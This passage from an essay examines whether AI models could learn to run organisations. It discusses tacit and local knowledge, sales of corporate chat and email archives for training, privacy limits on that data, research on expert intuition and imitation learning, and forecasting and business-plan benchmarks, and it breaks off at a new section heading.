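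The reply succeeds against the argument as it stands, because programmers no longer need to state the steps. But it requires examples that contain the information the expert used. A radiologist may be unable to explain what makes a shadow look like a tumour, but everything the radiologist saw is in the scan. By contrast, a chancellor who correctly interprets a dean's silence is using information that isn't in the file.

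Suppose the chancellor goes ahead whenever a dean's silence means agreement and delays whenever it means opposition, and that the two are equally common. The minutes record "no comments" both times. A model that learns by imitation from the minutes learns

P(go ahead | minutes) = Σ P(go ahead | minutes, meaning) × P(meaning | minutes)

where the sum covers both meanings. This comes to 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5, or one-half. The model matches the chancellor half the time, and a million more sets of minutes would leave it there. Now suppose that a sound recording contains enough in the dean's tone to tell the meanings apart nine times in ten. A model trained on recordings could then match the chancellor 90 per cent of the time, even if neither the chancellor nor the developer could say what it was about the tone.

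Rules that nobody can state are therefore much less of an obstacle than they were in 1980, but unrecorded information is as much of an obstacle as ever.

### The customer-support study

The best-known evidence that a model can pick up tacit skill comes from a call centre. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and most of the customers were small firms in the United States. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time working out what was wrong.

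The tool read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained a language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on the firm's past chats, without asking the best agents what their rules were. The training data also recorded whether the agent in each chat had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the agent was one of the firm's best.

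The firm introduced the tool gradually, mostly over the winter of 2020–21, and about 1,600 of the agents received it. This let the researchers compare agents who had just got access with those still waiting, before and after each change. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 per cent. Agents who had the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents who had more than six months' experience but no tool. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

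Three further findings suggest that the tool was passing on the best agents' skill:

- The weaker agents' messages became more similar to those of the strongest agents.
- When the software broke down, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something.
- Gains were largest on moderately rare problems, which an individual agent seldom meets but which appear often enough in the firm's archive.

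It is less clear how much of that skill was tacit, because the tool also pointed agents to the right technical documents, which helps a newcomer even without any unwritten knowledge. And since the best agents gained so little, the study is evidence that a model can spread existing skill, not that it can exceed it. Still, spreading the skill of good chief executives would be worth a lot to a company with a mediocre one.

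Support chats are also an easier case than management. The agent and the customer communicate only in writing, so the transcript contains nearly everything that either knew about the other, whereas a manager may also notice that a dean has gone quiet in a meeting. Both sides want the customer's problem solved, and they usually know within an hour whether it has been. The same few hundred problems also recur. The study covers about three million chats, which at 40 minutes each represent two million hours of work, or about 1,000 working years. Universities could not supply as many examples of department closures, since three million would be ten for every academic department in the world.

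Management includes work of this kind. A chief executive's staff answer routine letters, prepare standard reports and check contracts, and a company's archive holds thousands of examples of each. The study supports training a model on those parts of the job. It has little bearing on whether the payroll company should enter the foreign market, a decision for which the archive might contain only two earlier examples, with no record of the conversations that settled them.

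### Knowledge of time and place

Some knowledge is easy to state but still missing from every training set. A salesperson at the payroll company may know that the largest employer in the next country is unhappy with its current supplier, and that its contract ends in June. That information could determine whether the company should open an office there, but it will be worthless by July.

The economist Friedrich Hayek described this kind of knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), calling it knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo ships, and an estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities. Hayek argued against central planning because a planner would need to collect such facts from millions of people, many of whom wouldn't think to report them, and statistics would average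 away the details that made them useful. He concluded that the person on the spot should decide, with prices carrying the necessary information from one person to another.

Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an essay from late 2023, applies Hayek's point to AI. Chess programs became unbeatable because the rules of chess are simple and both players can see the whole board, so more computing power always helps. The essay argues that running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge, much of which is in people's heads and private databases and in no public data set. More reading doesn't supply that knowledge. A physics student who has reached the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks won't become superhuman by reading 200, since the other 180 mostly repeat the same material.

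This is a fair point about a model that has read everything ever published about payroll software, since another thousand management books would not mention the contract that ends in June. The essay also predicted that models would start to level off at about human performance on many tasks. METR found that they usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation, which suggests the prediction was too pessimistic for tasks with checkable answers.

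The essay's conclusion is about who will control the useful knowledge. It predicts many specialised AI systems instead of one that is best at everything. For example, it expects rocket companies to build, or help build, the best AI for designing rockets. It accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, and it does not conclude that AI can't run organisations.

Local knowledge is also a different problem from tacit knowledge, and a simpler one to solve. A model can find out that a contract ends in June by reading the company's sales notes, without being trained on that fact. New chief executives from another industry start with no local knowledge and spend their first months asking questions. A model could do the same, and it could also read every message in the company on its first day, which no planner of Hayek's time could have done.

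This works only if the notes exist, and companies are already trying to make sure they do. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) reports that staff are under growing pressure to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information, and that AI systems could become a "corporate sponge of knowledge" that listens to every meeting. People may not cooperate. A department head who knows that half of the department's students are about to transfer has good reason to hide this from a system that also recommends closures. Human leaders have the same difficulty, but they can also learn about such problems informally, for example over lunch with someone from a neighbouring department.

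### What organisations write down

Most organisations keep far more records than they did when Mintzberg followed his five executives. The gaps in these records follow a pattern because people write them with a reader in mind.

| Record | What it contains | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Email and chat | Requests, facts, arguments, who wrote to whom and when | Phone calls, corridor talk, anything the writer would not want to see in court |
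| Minutes | Attendance, motions, votes | Tone, silences, the bargaining before the meeting |
| Accounts | Costs and income by category | Why anyone spent the money, and what the alternatives would have cost |
| Plans and reports | The chosen option and the case for it | Options that nobody raised, and reasons that would look bad in public |

It is hardest to recover why an option was never raised. Most of Nebraska–Lincoln's departments never appeared on the chancellor's list. Some had good numbers. For others, perhaps everyone in the room knew that the alumni would revolt, or an administrator privately considered closure and dropped the idea. The archive records none of these reasons. A model trained on it can learn which options leaders discussed, but can't easily infer whether the others were foolish, forbidden or just overlooked. It may then propose closing a department that nobody would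 dare to touch, which is sometimes a blunder and sometimes the fresh idea the university needed.

Private conversations are missing from these records because people choose not to put them in writing. American public universities generally have to release records requested under state law, so officials who want to speak freely use the phone. Lawyers advise company staff to do much the same. The more sensitive the decision, the less likely the real discussion was in writing.

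Stated reasons are also unreliable, like the stated purposes in Mintzberg's notes. A published plan gives the reasons its author is willing to defend. For example, a chancellor who closes a department partly because its head is very hard to work with may cite only enrolment.

Readers can still infer some of what an archive leaves out. If a vice-president defends a plan in the morning, takes a phone call from a regent an hour later and then sends round a different plan, a reader can guess what the call was about. Historians and litigators work this way, and a model can do it across millions of messages. People also gossip in writing, so a remark like "I think the dean hated it" often turns up in someone's chat history soon after a meeting. Nobody has measured how much of leaders' knowledge a model could reconstruct this way. The amount would depend on how much people in the organisation communicate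 in writing, and a company whose staff all work from home may leave an almost complete record of some decisions.

### Buying records of work

AI developers now pay for such records. The chief executive of Protege, a company that prepares businesses' internal data for sale, says AI labs have more or less scraped the whole internet and now need real interactions between people. Protege handled at least $100 million of data deals in 2026 up to August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The report explains that the records are attractive because together they show a piece of work from start to finish. With an IT fault, for example, the support ticket records that an employee can't log in, the chat shows engineers discussing the cause, an email gives the solution, and the code history contains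 the repair.

Individual workers are one source of data. OpenAI has asked contractors to upload work from their past or current jobs, according to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*. Each submission pairs a request, such as a manager's instructions, with the file the contractor produced in response, and OpenAI wants the file itself, not a summary. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that contractors have to remove confidential material themselves, and that OpenAI gives them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to do it.

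A pair like this is good data for training a model to carry out instructions. For the department decision, the request might be to find $27.5 million in savings, and the file would be the final plan. The pair leaves out the decision to make that request and every draft that somebody rejected.

Whole archives contain more of the discussion. Many come from companies that are closing, whose owners have little else to sell. SimpleClosure, which helps founders shut down their start-ups, also lets them sell their code and records of how their teams worked. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that SimpleClosure's data marketplace has handled more than 150 deals and that the firm expects to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of 2026. Brokers also approach healthy companies, asking for documents, emails, chat messages and sometimes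 transcripts of calls, according to another *Media Monitor* item (2026) about a WIRED investigation.

The largest known sale is of data from Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. A judge approved the sale to Google in November, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026).

| Records | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit Airlines: about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, plus other files | $10 million | Smalley |
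| Internal files of companies that brokers approached | $350,000 to $1.8 million in the pitches | Newsroom America |
| Warmly, a start-up about to be bought: chats, files, code records, meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000 (Warmly refused) | 财联社 |
| A closed crypto start-up: code | About $25,000 | Newsroom America |
| The same start-up: chats, documents and designs | Probably about $15,000, not yet paid | Newsroom America |

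Google paid less than two cents for each Spirit message, and may have paid only about 0.4 cents. The lower figure is based on a court filing released in November, which listed about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million chat items, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026).

Very few of the messages can be about running the airline as a whole. If Spirit's twenty most senior managers had each sent 100 messages every working day for ten years, they would account for five million of the 600 million, or less than 1 per cent. The rest would come from crew schedulers, mechanics, accountants and other staff. This is excellent material for training a model to do their jobs. It may also help a model do the chief executive's job, which requires understanding how an airline works. But it records the strategic decisions of only one company, which failed.

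Archives sold by failed companies correct one fault in the public record, which mostly covers companies that survived. If developers buy enough of these archives, they could see how a hundred start-ups convinced themselves to make the same mistake. But the sellers differ from the organisations a model would run, since a two-year-old start-up with eight staff has no union, regents or tenured professors. None of the archives in the table came from a university.

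It is unknown whether any of this improves a model. According to Newsroom America, no company has published a test that compares training on real workplace data with the alternatives. Surge AI buys such data for practice environments for AI agents. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, says one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, email and calendars combined if the conversations are varied and deep enough. High prices show that buyers expect the data to be useful, but that expectation may be a guess.

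### Recording staff and inventing companies

AI developers also have thousands of employees of their own, and Microsoft, Meta and xAI all get training data from theirs, according to Holmes and Mann's *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees*. Recording how people use their computers captures skills that their messages leave out, without anyone having to explain them. For example, when a program shows an error, an experienced worker clicks in the right place without writing about it.

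The method suits office work much better than running an organization. Mintzberg's executives spent about a fifth of their time at their desks and more than half in meetings. Many of those meetings would now take place on a screen, where software can record them, but it would still miss the conversations people have as they leave a meeting room.

If real records are too scarce or too private, developers can pay experts to write simulated ones. OpenAI's Stagecraft project pays 3,000 to 4,000 freelance specialists at least $50 an hour to write realistic simulations of work in hundreds of occupations, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). The specialists invent a character, set goals and write the requests that person would get. Their work goes through three reviews before OpenAI uses it. If 3,000 specialists each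 worked 100 hours at the lowest rate, OpenAI would pay $15 million, 1.5 times what Google paid for Spirit's archive.

Others simulate whole workplaces. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that Plato, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $16 million to create simulated jobs in which agents can learn. The data company Turing describes its own product in *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026). It is built around an invented mattress-and-sleep brand called Cirrus Sleep, with more than 1,100 files covering the brand's first financial year. The files include accounts, contracts, payroll, board papers, customer support and a year of internal chat. Finance and operations specialists have written more than 500 tasks for this simulated company. Turing's CEO Bench is unrelated to Chen and colleagues' *CEO-BENCH*.

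Some of the numbers in Cirrus Sleep conflict by design. The accounts give one count of orders and the sales system gives another, as happens in real companies, and the model has to work out which to trust for the purpose at hand. Weichsel argues that the hard part of real work is often finding out things like who produced a file, which of five conflicting figures is authoritative, and what the board actually approved. Much of this is what Collins calls relational knowledge, which employees haven't written down because everyone around them knows it too.

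Invented companies also avoid the privacy problem, and their authors can include the private conversations that real archives lack. But they contain only what their authors think to include. Expert systems had a similar but more severe problem, because their authors had to write rules instead of examples. A former finance director who invents an argument between two managers may get the tone right without being able to explain what makes it right, as novelists do. Collective knowledge is harder to supply this way, because an invented university senate has only the customs and old grievances that its author thought to give it.

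### Privacy limits

Developers may have to accept limits on the data they buy, as Google did in the Spirit sale. The flight attendants' union dropped its objection after Google agreed to exclude health records, alcohol and drug tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. Google also promised not to try to identify anyone. An independent assessor, whom the union helps choose, will review the data after identifying details are removed.

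Disciplinary records are sensitive for good reason, but they also show some of the hardest decisions managers make about people. Removing names causes a subtler loss. If a dean who goes quiet before voting no appears as a different unnamed speaker in each meeting, no reader can spot the habit. Developers can keep such patterns visible by using consistent code names, but the patterns also make it easier to work out who somebody is. *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a letter in which 121 members of Congress warned that removing direct identifiers "does not necessarily make a dataset anonymous". A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed a brief on the flight attendants' behalf, also doubts that anonymising can fully solve the problem, according to EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and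 Emails*.

The loss may matter less than it seems, because training would aim to teach the model a general skill at noticing people's habits, and that doesn't require learning the habits of particular people at Spirit. The model could then apply the skill to the named records of whichever organisation it runs.

The law may restrict supply further. No US federal law bans employers from selling workers' data, according to a law professor cited by Newsroom America. But *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a bill in Washington state would stop companies from selling such records even with identifying details removed. Its sponsor complains that employers can treat workers' messages "like scrap metal". Europe is already stricter. SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups to train its Grok models, but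 in Europe a defunct company can't sell data it never had the right to sell, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026). Universities face a further restriction because US federal law protects student records.

### Assistants that watch executives

Neither the archives of closed companies nor invented archives include a chief executive thinking aloud. The ideal data set would contain every thought, conversation and message of a successful leader over several years, along with what happened next. No such data set can exist, because people have too many thoughts to write down and most of those thoughts aren't in words.

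Developers could capture some of what records leave out by selling executives an assistant. A model that sits in on meetings, drafts letters and helps to weigh options would record much that never reaches an archive. If the head of the payroll company consults it about buying a local firm and drops the idea ten minutes later, the assistant has a record of an option that no one else heard about. It can also prompt the executive for the reason while they still remember it. Based on the meeting figures in Porter and Nohria's study, one chief executive's meetings come to about 27 million tokens a year, so 1,000 willing executives would produce 27 billion. That is little text by pretraining standards, but it would be a very large sample of how leaders talk when they make decisions.

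The difficulty is finding willing executives. They would be letting a supplier that may also serve their rivals hear plans they hide from their own staff. Courts can also demand transcripts, so the company's lawyers have a reason to turn the assistant off for the meetings that matter. And people talk differently when they know a machine is recording. An executive who wants a colleague's real opinion of a job candidate will probably ask where nothing is being recorded.

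## Expert judgement and whether copying it is enough

Suppose enough executives accepted such an assistant to give a developer a thorough record of how good leaders decide. A model trained to make the same choices would copy the leaders' mistakes as well as their skill. Its usefulness would depend on how reliable experienced people's judgement is, which varies a lot between kinds of decision.

### Intuition as recognition

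Experienced people often know what to do before they can explain why. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wrote in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation matches a pattern the person remembers, and that memory includes an answer.

William Chase and Simon had found evidence for this in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner chess positions for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild the board. When the positions came from real games, the master placed about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner, which showed that the master's advantage came from a large stock of familiar patterns rather than a better memory in general.

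The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986). The commanders had compared two or more options in fewer than 12 per cent of those decisions. Usually a commander recognised the type of fire, thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. One lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed, and put it down to a sixth sense. The main fire was in the basement. When Klein questioned him, the lieutenant recalled that the room had been too hot and too quiet for the small kitchen fire the crew thought they were fighting.

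Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, was an obvious opponent. But Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough that cues the expert can observe predict what will happen.
- The expert has had a lot of practice, with prompt and clear feedback, in which to learn those cues.

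A fire commander meets both conditions. Someone who picks individual shares fails the first, because the price already reflects most of what anyone can observe. How confident people feel doesn't show whether their judgement is sound, since a false pattern feels just like a true one. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

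Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A manager who judges a new recruit promising, and then gives that recruit the best projects, will often seem to have been right too.

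### Hiring, pricing, buying and closing

Leaders' decisions meet the two conditions to very different degrees.

| Decision | Do visible cues predict the result? | Practice and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Moderately | Many cases, but results take months and only cover people who got the job |
| Pricing | Fairly well for an existing product | Frequent, with sales figures in days or weeks |
| Buying a company | Weakly | A few in most careers, with years to wait |
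| Closing a department | Nobody knows | One or two in a career, and the president may leave first |

The best evidence on expert judgement comes from hiring. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues pooled decades of studies. Ratings from unstructured interviews had a correlation of 0.19 with later job performance, compared with 0.42 for interviews that put the same job-related questions to every candidate. So interviews can provide useful cues about how someone will perform, but interviewers who follow their instincts miss many of them.

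A manager who sets prices can get thousands of prompt results and still not learn, because people learn only about the prices they try. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most chains charge nearly the same price in rich and poor areas, and estimated that this costs the median chain about $16 million a year.

*Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2018) compared companies that had bid closely against each other for the same acquisition target. Their share prices had moved together for three years before the deal, but over the three years after it, the losers outperformed the winners by 24 per cent. The winning executives were presumably confident in their bids, and a model trained on their choices would learn to bid as they did.

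A chief executive may have excellent intuition about a customer's mood and very poor intuition about which company to buy. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and say it is common in professional work. It complicates imitation learning because a model trained to copy an admired leader learns from that person's choices in both areas.

### Models that beat the people they copy

Researchers fitted models to experts' choices long before neural networks became practical. In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963), Edward Bowman studied managers who set production and staffing levels in factories. Management scientists at the time worked out the best rule from a factory's costs. Bowman took a rule of the same general form but used regression to fit its coefficients to the managers' past decisions. In several of his cases, following the fitted rule would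 have cost less than the managers' actual decisions.

Bowman's explanation was that experienced managers are about right on average but erratic. They overreact to yesterday's phone call or this morning's shortage. If the cost of an error rises with its square, the average cost is

average cost = b² + v

where b is the manager's average error (bias) and v is the variance of their decisions around that average. Suppose the best order is 100 units, and a manager orders 105 on average with a standard deviation of 20. The cost is 25 + 400, or 425. A rule fitted to enough of the manager's orders would choose 105 every time, at a cost of 25. It keeps the whole of the bias and still removes 94 per cent of the cost.

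Lewis Goldberg found the same effect in clinical psychologists. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), 29 clinicians judged from test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each clinician's judgements. For most of the 29, diagnoses from the fitted sum were more accurate than the clinician's own. Robyn Dawes listed this result alongside others in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

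| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The last row concerns a real university decision, since the judges were the committee that admitted the students. The model of the committee's judgements performed better than the committee itself.

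But the column of random weights limits what anyone can conclude about copying. Dawes chose the size of each weight at random and fixed only its direction, so that higher test scores always counted in a student's favour. The resulting weighted sums did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, so the models gained nothing from copying how the experts balanced one fact against another. The experts contributed only which facts to look at and which way each one points, and a developer can learn that by asking them.

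### When the expert beats the copy

Psychologists have an equation that gives the conditions for a model to beat its judge. The judge's accuracy, as a correlation with the outcome, is

accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | How well the best weighted sum of the recorded facts predicts the outcome |
| S | How closely the judge's choices follow the judge's own weighted sum |
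| G | How well the judge's sum agrees with the best one |
| C | How well the judge's departures from their own sum predict what the best sum misses |

The model of the judge has an accuracy of G × E. If C is zero, the judge's own accuracy is G × E × S, which is lower because nobody is perfectly consistent. With G at 0.8, E at 0.6 and S at 0.7, the model's accuracy is 0.48 and the judge's is 0.34.

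When C is large, the judge's apparent inconsistency is useful information. With the same figures, the judge predicts better than the model once C passes about 0.25. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula may accurately predict that a professor goes to the cinema on Friday nights, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. In the clinical and admissions studies, the judge and the model had the same file, so the judge rarely knew anything the model didn't. A chancellor who changes a decision after a dean goes quiet has information outside the file, and a model of the chancellor would treat the change as noise.

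The four tasks were also simple, in that more of each desirable quality is always better. A weighted sum can't represent interactions between factors, such as a price that works only with a small support team.

Neural networks can represent such combinations, but they can also copy managers' inconsistency. Imitation learning trains a model to give each choice a probability. If managers approve a request 70 per cent of the time in some situation, and the developer has the model choose at random with those odds, the model will be as inconsistent as the managers. If the model always picks the most likely option instead, it removes the inconsistency, much as Bowman's rule did. It then makes the majority's choice every time, even in situations where most managers are wrong.

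*Transcendence* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chess. The researchers trained a model only on games between fairly weak players, rated below 1,000. When the model nearly always played its most likely move, it reached a rating of about 1,500. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them in the same way, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in those games. Voting cancels mistakes only when people make different ones, and executives who read the same books and hire the same consultants may make the same ones.

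### How small errors build up

Goldberg's clinicians judged one patient at a time, and a wrong diagnosis did not change the next patient's scores. In a company, each decision changes the situation the leader faces next. Suppose a model copies the careful chief executive of a payroll company but sets one price too low. Three months later the company has more customers than its support staff can handle. The executive never got into that position, so the records contain no example of how to get out of it, and the model's next choice is more likely to be wrong too.

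In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the model departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, and that a bad step costs at most 1. Over an episode of T steps, they proved,

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps that mistake can spoil.

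A model with an error rate of one in a thousand steps loses 0.1 on average over 100 steps if it recovers at once from each mistake, and about 4.9 if it never recovers. Over 10 steps, the model that never recovers loses about 0.055, so making the task ten times longer increases its average loss nearly ninetyfold.

In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy in which the model acts, the expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the developer adds those answers to the training data. The gap between the model's performance and the expert's then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could have recovered easily from the model's mistakes. It is easy to ask a driver what to do when a car has drifted towards the kerb. A chief executive can also say what they would do about too many customers and too few support staff, but the second condition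 in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* applies here too, and an executive who has never been in that position may not know what to do.

Later theory is more encouraging. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed plain imitation with the same logarithmic penalty that developers use in pretraining. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, they showed that the extra cost is at most about

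R × log(N) / n

where R is the most that an episode's total score can vary, N is the number of policies the model could learn, and n is the number of recorded episodes. T does not appear. The penalty measures how well the model predicts the expert's entire sequence of choices, so a low penalty means that the model seldom leaves the expert's path at all. If every step can cost up to 1, then R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to length, not to its square.

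The result holds only if the model uses one policy throughout, as a neural network does, instead of learning a separate rule for each step. One of the N policies must also be the expert's own, which is impossible if the expert relies on things the model never receives, such as the dean's tone. For experts who choose inconsistently, as Bowman's managers did, the loss may shrink only with the square root of n. Because n counts whole episodes, a developer who wanted to copy how someone runs a university from start to finish might have a few hundred presidencies to learn from. The quadratic growth in error that Ross and Bagnell described is a worst case that good training can often avoid, but the better guarantee requires records that few developers of an AI chief executive would have.

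### Forecasts, which get scored

A model can acquire judgement without copying experts. Forecasting, for example, requires judgement, and every forecast can eventually be scored against what happened. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. In the Summer 2025 Cup, a bot that combined one of Google's Gemini models with a news search came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

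A closer comparison, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), matched ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20. Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a rival test, also concluded that models had probably caught up with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

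Part of this success may itself come from copying. For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested did reliably better than repeating that price. The two that came closest were a bot and the median of the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. On those questions, a model can therefore match the best human forecasters by copying the market price.

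de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a different explanation for the bots' progress. A human forecaster often uses judgement as a short cut, because the full analysis would take too long. A model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. De Neufville works with the company that built it, but he had argued a year earlier that models couldn't compete. If he is right, some of what people call a leader's judgement may also be a substitute for analysis that a model could simply carry out.

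A leader deciding between options needs conditional forecasts, a less common kind that predicts what will happen under each option. The board of the payroll company, for example, wants to know what its profit will be if it enters the market and if it stays out. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says models now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because once the company enters the market, nobody will find out whether the forecast for staying out was right.

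### Research proposals, which do not

Some judgements are never scored against outcomes, or are scored too late for the result to be useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on one such judgement, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. A university makes a similar choice whenever it funds one project over another.

A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these judgements an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of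 the time, and the worst agreed 41 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing here, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that models improve at whatever events or tests can score and stay bad at everything else. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models used very little text to reason and could not search the web. The forecasting bots could reason at length and search the web.

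Fable 5 also did much worse when the two proposals answered the same question. It agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies a score of only about a quarter on the other 18, well below chance. On those 18 pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on these pairs. So part of the gap comes from models following the prompt too closely, which developers may be able to train away.

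Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' past preferences to learn from. Only some models improved, and the models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such rules might still be enough to do well on a test.

### Ranking new ventures

Business plans are closer to a chief executive's work, and researchers have tested language models on them against both expert judgement and actual results. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, Anil Doshi and colleagues (2025) compared language models with experts in two studies, each using 60 business models. AI had written the first set, and people had entered the second in a competition. Single evaluations by language models were often inconsistent and biased. When the researchers combined many evaluations, from different language models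 given different roles and instructions, the rankings resembled those of human experts. This is the effect Bowman described, except that the noise was in the language models' judgements instead of people's.

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested models against actual outcomes, using 9,000 anonymised profiles of company founders. The models had to predict which founders had succeeded. Random picks would be right 1.9 per cent of the time. Leading venture capital firms achieved 2.9 times that rate, and the model DeepSeek-V3 more than six times. But the outcomes were already public when the developers trained the models, so a model that identified a founder could have recalled the outcome instead of predicting it. Anonymising the profiles reduced the risk of identification by more than 90 per cent but did not eliminate it.

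Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde avoided this problem in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026). They took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. Models ranked the 30 projects by comparing them two at a time. The researchers also collected rankings from 346 experienced managers and three investors with MBAs, then waited for the results.

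The human rankings correlated with the money the projects raised at between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models passed 0.6, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74, putting nearly four out of five pairs in the right order. Combining people with models did not beat the best model alone.

Thirty projects is a small sample, and by a standard approximation the 0.74 could easily be anything from 0.52 to 0.87. Kickstarter also suits a model that has read a lot of the internet, since a campaign lasts weeks and its success depends on whether a written pitch appeals to the public. Predicting whether the company will still be in business five years later is a different task. Still, the study bears directly on copying, because a perfect copy of the best human ranking would have scored 0.45. If the researchers had graded the models by agreement with the managers, as *TASTE* does with its researchers, the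 best model would have lost marks for correct judgements that differed from the managers'.

### When experts disagree

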